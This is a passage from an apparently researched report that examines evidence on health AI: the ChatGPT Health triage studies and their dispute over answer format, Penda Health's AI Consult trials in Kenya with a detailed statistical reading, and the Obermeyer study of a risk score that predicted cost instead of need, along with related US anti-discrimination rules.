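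Three other recent studies have similar gaps:

- Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 patients at a Boston clinic talk to AMIE, a Google system that takes a medical history, before their appointments. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. There was no comparison group, and a doctor watched every conversation and corrected errors afterwards.
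- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a trial offered to 5,960 US adults. People who used a structured chatbot more often felt prepared for their visit than those who used a minimally prompted one, but the study did not measure their health.
- *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes four studies with a total of 163 people, who brought their own health questions. In a randomised comparison, participants rated a chatbot that asked for context as more helpful than a standard one.

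None of these studies compares the decisions of people using a 2026 chatbot with those of people using a search engine. Users probably now leave out less information when the chatbot interviews them, but the studies don't show whether the whole gap has closed.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested its advice on how urgently someone needs care, known as *triage*. They found that in 51.6% of emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*).

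The study used 60 case descriptions, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to a doctor, which produced 960 replies. Only four of the 60 cases were clear emergencies. They covered an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. The 51.6% under-triage rate for emergencies is therefore 33 of 64 replies, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 replies under-triaged the patient.

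The prompt required the model to answer with one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for the emergency department, using only the information in the message and asking no questions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that this "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had designed the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

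Researchers at Macquarie University then tested the effect of the format and reported in March 2026 that five other models were 6.4 percentage points more accurate when they received messages in a patient's style and could answer freely. They blamed the format rather than the models' ability. On one asthma case, three of the models chose the emergency department in 0 to 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in every run when they could write freely.

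That first study used 17 new cases, written by the researchers with the help of language models. In a later version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the original 60 cases through six models, and the result reversed. They now say their earlier claim does not hold in general.

| Message | Form of answer | Accurate on all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
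|---|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the answer rules | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The rate of under-triage varies threefold across formats, although the clinical facts stay the same. All the free-text replies counted as under-triage fell into the category "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but many of them told the patient to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Two language models scored the replies, with instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so the scores leave out advice that a patient might well have followed.

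Neither study gives a reliable figure for how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. The 51.6% depends too heavily on one asthma case and on the format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. In every format they tested, the asthma case without test results usually got advice less urgent than emergency care. The doctor who checked their results did not agree that the case was clearly an emergency, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay such a patient. Some of the apparent error is therefore a disagreement between doctors.

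Missed emergencies have appeared in more than one product and more than one test. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three newer models answered questions about breathing problems. On high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

Neither Ramaswamy and colleagues nor Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested real patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the British trial to argue that results would be worse with real users, because they would leave out symptoms. But real users can also answer questions, which the test did not allow. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose conversations with scripted patients, whose answers the researchers write in advance. This would show whether a chatbot asks the right questions. Unlike scripted patients, however, real ones may not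 have an answer, for example because they don't own a glucose meter, or may decide to wait until morning.

The argument about letters is also weaker against another Mount Sinai finding. ChatGPT Health can show a crisis helpline banner, which is separate from the triage answer. The banner appeared for only four of 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had a specific method in mind, it appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the message also included normal test results.

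### Who is helped and who is left out

A chatbot has the most to offer people who have no doctor to call. DHInsights, citing OpenAI, reports that roughly 70% of the health conversations happen outside normal clinic hours, and that more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over 30 minutes from a hospital. For these people the realistic alternative is a search engine or their own judgement, which the comparison group in the British trial also relied on. But that group could also use the NHS website. Where no such free, reliable source exists, a chatbot might help more than it did in the trial.

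Mistakes also do more harm to people who lack insurance or a doctor. In 65% of its replies about problems that patients could have managed at home, ChatGPT Health recommended unnecessarily urgent care, usually an appointment. That is a nuisance for an insured patient, but it may mean a large bill for someone who pays for each visit. If the chatbot wrongly reassures someone who has no doctor, that person is less likely to get a second opinion. Relatives don't always provide an independent one, because what they say can change the chatbot's advice. In borderline cases, the advice changed in 13.3% of replies with statements from friends or family, compared with 3.3% without them, although most of the changed advice was still medically acceptable.

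People who describe their symptoms poorly probably gain most from a chatbot that asks questions. The Google study provides less evidence about them than its size suggests, because Breda and colleagues removed conversations that a language model classified as having too little information for any medical assessment. The accuracy figures therefore come from conversations in which people gave a usable account.

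Chatbots are also more accurate when users provide test results. In the Mount Sinai study, adding measurements such as blood tests and vital signs raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly by preventing false alarms. In the Macquarie study, free-text answers were 84.7% accurate with such data and 72.6% accurate without it. People who own monitoring devices or have recent test results can therefore expect better advice than people who have neither, even when both use the same free chatbot.

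The studies provide little information about age, education or language. Bean and colleagues matched their groups to the UK population and recorded participants' education and fluency in English, but everyone had to speak English and belong to an online panel. Their main results are averages over all participants, and the breakdown by sex and the checks on education and fluency are in supplementary tables. Even a full breakdown would be imprecise, because a minority making up a tenth of the sample would supply only about 60 responses per group.

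Ramaswamy and colleagues varied race and sex and found no significant effect, but their data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. In the Google study, only 5% of participants were 70 or older, and the researchers had no data on education or ethnicity for the Fitbit users. The Boston clinic study accepted only patients whose main language was English, who used the clinic's online portal and who had a computer, since AMIE did not run on phones. These rules made the study easier to run but excluded many of the people who find it hardest to get medical advice elsewhere.

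## An AI assistant for clinicians in Kenya

At Penda Health, a network of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians examine patients and type notes, and a tool called AI Consult uses a language model to check the notes for mistakes. In two studies in 2025, clinicians who had the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but neither study showed that their patients did better.

Most of Penda's clinicians are *clinical officers*, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that the team may see five or six patients an hour.

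### What happens during a visit

The clinician fills in an electronic record in stages: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medication. Each time the clinician leaves one of these fields, the record system sends everything entered so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of local guidelines. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the three possible results:

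- Green means no concerns. A tick appears, and the clinician carries on.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open the message.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. A message pops up, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but may still leave the decision unchanged.

In one case, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. A red alert appeared because nothing in the record suggested the kind of infection metronidazole treats, and the clinician removed the prescription. Yellow alerts can matter too. Njeri thought a feverish four-month-old had a cold until a yellow alert flagged the baby's fast heart rate. Njeri then listened to the heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

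At first, clinicians who had the tool ended 35–40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same as colleagues for whom the software ran silently in the background. Penda then recruited enthusiastic clinicians to coach the others and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, compared with 40% in the silent group. The first study therefore tested the model together with the coaching and peer comparisons.

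### The first study

Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 doctors rated the written records of a random sample of 5,666, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the record from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, then rated the records using the same instructions.

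| Fall in errors with the tool | Doctors | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

These are relative reductions for the period after the first month. By the doctors' ratings, the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, and the share with a diagnostic error from about 35% to 29%. The rates are high partly because the standard was strict; for example, prescribing any antibiotic without a documented reason received the lowest score.

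Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the tool group and 4.3% in the comparison group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer, so even a clear difference would have been hard to trust.

Another result from these calls makes patients' behaviour harder to interpret as an outcome. Of the patients whose medication the doctors considered inappropriate, 7.9% sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients go elsewhere when they don't get the medicines they feel they need. A tool that prevents unnecessary prescriptions could therefore lead more patients to visit other clinics while improving their care.

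### Language models as graders

Treatment errors fell by about 22% according to GPT-4.1's ratings and by 13% according to the doctors'. GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors more than they agreed with each other, but this alone does not show that its estimate is more accurate. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two doctors judging whether a treatment plan contained an error scored 0.22, while GPT-4.1 and a doctor scored 0.35.

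But a grader can agree well with doctors overall and still favour one group. For weeks, AI Consult had shown clinicians what a language model checks for in a medical record. The grader, another language model, may then score their records higher because they have learned this, even where their care is no better. Korom and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, as an example of Goodhart's law.

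The gap between GPT-4.1's estimate and the doctors' also depends on the statistical method. The researchers used two methods to adjust for clinic, patient characteristics and the grouping of visits by clinician. With one, GPT-4.1's estimate falls to 12.8%, compared with 12.2% for the doctors. With the other, it stays at 19.9%, compared with 12.5%. The larger figure is therefore weak evidence of a larger effect. Researchers could check for bias by comparing the model's scores with the doctors' separately for records written with and without the tool. If the model gave higher scores than the doctors only to records written with the tool, its estimate would be biased.

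### The randomised trial

The second study followed patients more closely. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

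The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know which clinicians had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event. The sponsor had announced the follow-up calls and the main aims beforehand in PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025). Only 90 patients were lost to follow-up, a great improvement on the first study, but 61 of them were in the tool group and 29 in the comparison group.

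In the main analysis, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The raw failure rate was therefore slightly higher with the tool, although the adjusted estimate favours it.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

An *odds ratio* divides the odds of failure (failures over non-failures) in one group by the odds in the other, so a value of 1 means no difference. The raw figures give:

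(102 / 4,591) ÷ (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

When an event is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks. The raw result therefore means about 8% more failures with the tool, and the adjusted result about 23% fewer.

The adjustment accounts for *clustering*. Patients who see the same clinician are affected by the same habits, and patients at the same clinic share its neighbourhood, laboratory and queues. Ninety patients of one clinician therefore provide less information than 90 patients who each saw a different clinician. Ignoring this would make the interval too narrow. Agweyu and colleagues used a model that allows each clinician and each clinic to have its own underlying failure rate.

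Such a model can also change the estimate itself if the two groups were distributed differently across clinics, as they were here. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the tool group but 9% of the comparison group. Pipeline supplied 90 patients with the tool and 585 comparison patients, while Kawangware supplied 329 with the tool and 24 comparison patients. In the first study, Penda had split the clinicians evenly within each clinic, but the trial's randomisation did not produce that balance.

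The trial's article does not give the number of failures at each clinic, so outsiders can't confirm that the uneven mix caused the reversal. They can work out how the failures would have to be split between the two sets of clinics for the mix to cause it. The table below uses the real patient numbers and totals, but the split is invented.

| | Without the tool: patients | Failures | With the tool: patients | Failures |
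|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clinics with more tool patients | 1,511 | 52 (3.4%) | 3,291 | 87 (2.6%) |
| Eight clinics with more comparison patients | 3,143 | 42 (1.3%) | 1,402 | 15 (1.1%) |
| All clinics | 4,654 | 94 (2.0%) | 4,693 | 102 (2.2%) |

In this example, the tool group does better in each set of clinics, with an odds ratio close to 0.77 in each, but worse overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It happens here because most of the tool group attended the clinics where treatment failed more often.

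The uneven mix could therefore explain the whole reversal only if the first eight clinics had about two and a half times the failure rate of the others, which is a large gap for a network with common protocols. Differences between individual clinicians may explain part of the reversal, since a few busy clinicians with many failures would affect the raw totals more than they would affect the model's estimate. Publishing the failures by clinic and clinician would settle the question.

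Two reports describe the same trial in opposite ways. Michigan Public reports a "23% decrease" in treatment failures, while University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw failure rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. Both say that the difference was not statistically significant. The 23% figure is adjusted, which makes it the better estimate because the groups attended such different clinics, but a reader who sees only that figure would not know how much it depends on the statistical model.

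### No benefit shown, or no benefit?

A trial's *power* is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference if an effect of a given size is real. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation for 80% power is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of patients per group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The researchers planned the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which takes about 2,300 patients per group. They expected clustering to raise that number by half, to about 3,500, and aimed to enrol 9,000 patients in total to allow for losses.

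Halving treatment failures was a lot to expect from advice that clinicians may ignore, especially as many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would be more realistic, and it is also about what the adjusted analysis estimated: five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting it takes:

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800 patients per group

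With the same allowance for clustering, the number rises to about 16,200 per group. A trial the size of Agweyu and colleagues' had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting such a fall.

Under the trial's planning assumption, enrolling more patients from the same 103 clinicians could never have solved the problem, because each additional patient of the same clinician adds less information than the one before. At 90 patients each, the trial would need about 360 clinicians, so Penda would have to recruit other health providers.

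Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on the trial, told the radio reporter that about 139,000 people would be needed. That number seems to fit hospitalisation and death better than treatment failure. The trial's article gives a figure of more than 100,000 patients for such rare events, and detecting a 25% reduction in them would take roughly 120,000 patients before adjusting for clustering.

"No benefit shown" means that the data are compatible with no effect. Concluding that there is "no benefit" would require an interval narrow enough to exclude any worthwhile improvement. This interval runs from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which includes the fall of ten that the researchers planned the trial to detect and the more realistic fall of five. If the true effect were five fewer failures per 1,000 and it held across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, about 2,000 patients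 a year would avoid a treatment failure, at a model cost of four cents per visit.

The same caution applies to harm. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the comparison group died or went to hospital, and the panel linked none of these events to the tool. But the interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with either a large reduction or almost a doubling in the odds of death or hospitalization. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary but warn that finding no difference does not establish that care is as safe with the tool as without it.

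### Better records and the care behind them

The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool, and all three intervals excluded 1. This is good evidence that the clinicians' records improved, and it agrees with the first study.

More specific measures of care did not show the same improvement. Clinicians made the right decision about whether to give feverish patients antibiotics in 42% of cases in the tool group and 46% in the comparison group. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults in the tool group and 5.5% in the comparison group. The groups also did not differ clearly in the use of malaria drugs or the diagnosis of malnutrition in children. Several of these comparisons involve too few patients to rule out an improvement,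 but none supports the panel's higher ratings.

The tool group appeared to do significantly worse on one measure. Clinicians identified 50% of adults as at risk of type 2 diabetes with the tool and 54% without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had picked out people who already had diabetes, so clinicians no longer recorded them as merely at risk. That would require about 135 additional patients with known diabetes in the tool group, but the article doesn't report how many there were. It does mention 32 diagnosed patients in the tool group and 33 in the comparison group, although these may be only new diagnoses. The difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested many secondary outcomes without correcting for their number. The practical loss was probably small, since clinicians tested only 5–6% of the people they identified.

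Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which is more than the cost of running the model. This comparison was not planned in advance, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified, so part of the tool's potential was going unused. Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives to encourage uptake.

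The amount of harmful advice found depends on the tool's version and on who reviews it. Penda's own staff had audited 100 uses of the earlier version, which clinicians had to open themselves, and found nothing harmful. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had a panel of doctors review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the visits. At that rate, an audit of 100 cases should find about eight. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 reached the final notes, so leaving the final decision to clinicians did not reliably keep harmful advice out, at least with that version of the tool. In 118 visits, however, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was gone from the final notes.

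### Who the results cover

The trial's subgroup analyses compared the tool's effect in children and adults, on weekdays and weekends, by day and by night, and in patients with and without certain priority conditions. None showed a clear difference, but some groups were very small. Only 356 patients came at night, so at a failure rate of 2% the researchers would expect about seven failures among them. Only 136 patients in the whole trial were over 55.

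The estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the statistical model draws each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. It does this most strongly for clinics with little data. Kawangware, for example, had 24 comparison patients, among whom only 0.5 failures would be expected. The analysis found little variation between clinics, but the interval for that variation was wide, so the tool may still work better in some clinics than in others.

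Differences between clinicians may matter more. In the first study, the 10% of clinicians who were best at resolving red alerts went from leaving one unresolved in 20% of visits to leaving none. Those who left the most unresolved had slipped back by the end of the study. Their patients could miss any benefit from the tool, and patients cannot know which kind of clinician is on duty.

The trial excluded people who needed emergency treatment, people who lacked the mental capacity to consent, and anyone researchers could not contact afterwards. It also excluded routine visits such as vaccinations and antenatal checks. Everyone in it attended a private urban clinic with regular audits and years of experience with digital records. The trial did not include rural patients or those who rely on public clinics. The tool might help these patients more than those in the trial, because their current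 care leaves more room for improvement, or less, because their clinics may lack the tests, drugs or internet connection to act on its advice.

Patients in the waiting room can also be worse off if the tool makes visits longer. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may have been temporary while staff learned the system. Neither study measured how long people waited or whether anyone gave up waiting.

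### A modest benefit or better paperwork

The adjusted estimate suggests a modest benefit, and the first study's follow-up calls provide weak evidence of one too. Better advice could also plausibly have changed the outcome in some individual cases. During the first study, a young adult in the comparison group died after coming in with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software, running silently, had produced several red alerts that the clinician could not see. An infant in the tool group also died after red alerts had recommended oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

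The trial may also have understated the effect. It began enrolling patients four days after the first study ended, so some comparison clinicians had probably just spent weeks using the tool. In the first study, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. If they kept those habits, the comparison group performed better than a group that had never used AI Consult would have.

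The tool may have improved paperwork rather than care, because the doctors who judged quality saw only what clinicians had written. A longer note can make the same prescription look better justified, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. By the end of the first study, their median note was about 600 characters, against 490 without the tool. The doctors also reported a fall in inappropriate medication, from 59% of visits to 52%. This is harder to attribute to wording alone, but they still judged whether the medicine was appropriate from the written history.

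*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem directly in two Nigerian clinics. Community health workers examined a patient, wrote a care plan and then revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor on site examined the same patient independently and later compared the two plans without being told which was which. The doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, and after 95% of visits they said that the feedback had helped them give better care. But the doctors saw no improvement in diagnosis. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by only 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, and the number of useless tests rose.

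For 59 of these patients, academic doctors who had only the written records also rated the plans. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The doctors who had examined the same patients found a drop of under 4 points, which could be due to chance. Laboratory results also gave little support to the academic doctors' more favourable ratings. The model's feedback led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and it didn't help health workers find more of the patients who had these conditions.

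This is the best available evidence that reading records can exaggerate how much an AI assistant improves care, but it does not establish whether that happened in Kenya. The Nigerian health workers had less responsibility in their normal work than Penda's clinical officers, and they used a different tool. Nobody carried out their plans, so the study has no patient outcomes. Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 patients partly because the first doctors' ratings had been extreme. Much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure, and the academic doctors may have known more about its long-term dangers.

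Both readings may be partly right. AI Consult could improve the wording of many records but the treatment of only a few patients, such as the baby with the heart murmur. One result from the Nigerian data fits this explanation, though it is statistically weak: the feedback slightly reduced the number of plans that the doctors considered most harmful. Penda could learn more without a trial of 30,000 people by having a second clinician examine a random sample of patients from both groups. If the tool improves only the records, the second clinician should find missed conditions and wrong prescriptions equally often in both groups.

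## A health-risk score that predicted cost instead of need

Penda's tool advised clinicians about patients already at a clinic. US health systems use software earlier, to choose which patients to offer extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that one widely used score understated how ill Black patients were because it predicted what their care would cost. Much of the auditing practice that followed stems from this study, which traced the harm to the choice of what to predict.

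### How the score worked

High-risk care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems reserve them for the patients they expect to need the most care. Health systems and insurers use risk scores to identify these patients, and by industry estimates they apply such scores to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

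At the academic hospital in the study, selection had three steps:

1. The software took a patient's insurance claims for one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race.
2. From these it predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year.
3. The hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. It automatically identified the top 3% of patients for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider the others above the 55th percentile.

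A model's *target* is the quantity it learns to predict. Cost was a reasonable target, since sicker patients cost more on average, insurers record costs precisely, and the programme aimed partly to save money. But spending also depends on how much care people receive. Care for Black patients in the study cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to discrimination and mistrust. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when assigned to a Black doctor.

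Suppose a hospital spends $7,500 per chronic condition on white patients and $6,000 on Black patients. The software correctly predicts that a group of patients will cost $30,000 each and gives them the same score, but the white patients in the group have four conditions and the Black patients have five. A more accurate cost forecast would not remove this difference in health.

### Calibrated on cost but not on health

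A score is *calibrated* across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Here R is the score, Y is the outcome, and E stands for the average. The definition leaves open which outcome to use. Obermeyer and colleagues checked both cost and health:

| Patients with equal scores | Black | White | Difference |
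|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
| Active chronic conditions, at the cut-off for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26% |

Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone corresponds to a difference of about 30% in death rates. Comparing the forecasts only with actual costs would not have revealed these differences, and the score would have appeared to treat the two groups alike.

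Some simpler checks would have been even more misleading. Black patients had slightly higher scores on average than white patients, and their care cost more overall ($8,442 a year, compared with $7,540). They made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of the patients above the automatic cut-off, which means the cut-off selected roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. Comparing selection rates by group exposes hidden disparities in the hiring algorithms covered later, but here it would have made the score appear to favor Black patients. Their disadvantage becomes visible only when an evaluator also takes illness into account. They had 1.9 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 1.2 for white patients.

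### How the researchers found it

Researchers outside a company usually have to guess how its algorithm works from the results. But Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores in use, the input data and the outcome the algorithm was built to predict, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. They linked the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings in the hospital's records, so they could measure health separately from the spending the software predicted.

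The researchers then compared how ill patients with equal scores were. These patients had the same claim to a place in the programme, so a gap in illness between Black patients and the others shows that Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. This comparison tests the score's calibration. The researchers chose calibration because it matched how the hospital used the score, and because a score can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once. The same conflict between definitions arose in Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot.

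The comparison could have been misleading if the programme had already improved the health of people with high scores. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of that kind. They showed who qualified for extra care but did not measure how much the patients who missed out were harmed. That harm depends on how much the care helps, and they say that the programmes are widely considered effective.

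### What a different target would change

The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, 2026) describe this as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. That is slightly misleading, because the 46.5% comes from a simulated swap of patients. The original researchers replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used patients' actual illnesses, which a forecast can only estimate. As they describe it, the procedure also never brought in sick white patients from below the cut-off.

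A more realistic test was to train new models on different targets. Obermeyer and colleagues built three, all without race as an input, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each one ranked highest:

| Target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of avoidable costs in top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
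| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubles the Black share, to 26.7%, which is still far below 46.5%. It is also worse at finding the most expensive patients: the top 3% then account for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%. But total cost was a questionable target even for saving money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes work mainly by preventing crises that need very expensive treatment, while spending on primary care and home help rises. A hospital that wants to save money would do better to predict avoidable cost, which would also select more Black patients.

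Doctors made the final decision on many patients, but they corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted illnesses from the same score bands.

### The manufacturer's response and later audits

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

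This is good evidence that the target caused most of the disparity. The size of the reduction is less surprising than it looks, because the new target included health and the test measured health. The result also came from stored data. When the study came out, the two sides were still working unpaid on a better score for a future version of the product.

Routine auditing has been slow to follow the 2019 finding. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, which cites that finding, reported that researchers had not agreed on a quantitative method for regularly checking deployed models for bias. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) proposed AEquity, a metric for finding bias in the data that developers use to build health algorithms. AEquity could help a developer catch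 a problem early, but a hospital would still need to check whom its current score leaves out. In June 2026, Obermeyer returned to the subject in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a KFF podcast episode about how far the industry had come since the 2019 study.

### Legal duties on health providers

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* lists risk prediction among their uses. The rule therefore probably covers a score that prompts doctors to consider a patient for extra care, although the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final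 Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* notes that it does not cover many other tools used in health care.

Providers had until May 1, 2025 to comply, including by making reasonable efforts to identify where they use these tools. That duty is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended protection to gender identity. HHS said in a Federal Register (2026) notice that the other provisions remain in force.

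Enforcement of the duty against a score like this one is much less certain. Even before the deadline, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* cited a reorganisation at HHS and the removal of online guidance as reasons for doubt. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for *disparate impact* under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact is an unequal effect that need not be intended, such as the effect of a score that predicts cost and leaves out race.

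HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, points out that the change is limited to Title VI. It adds that individuals now have no effective recourse for disparate impact under that law, because the Supreme Court had already ruled in 2001 that they cannot sue for it. But Section 1557 takes its protection against racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that an unintended disparity no longer violates either law.

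Much now depends on what hospitals demand before they buy AI systems. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) gives hospital leaders an equity checklist to use before purchase, sample contract clauses and a tiered approach for small hospitals. Runquist also warns that the evidence is most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

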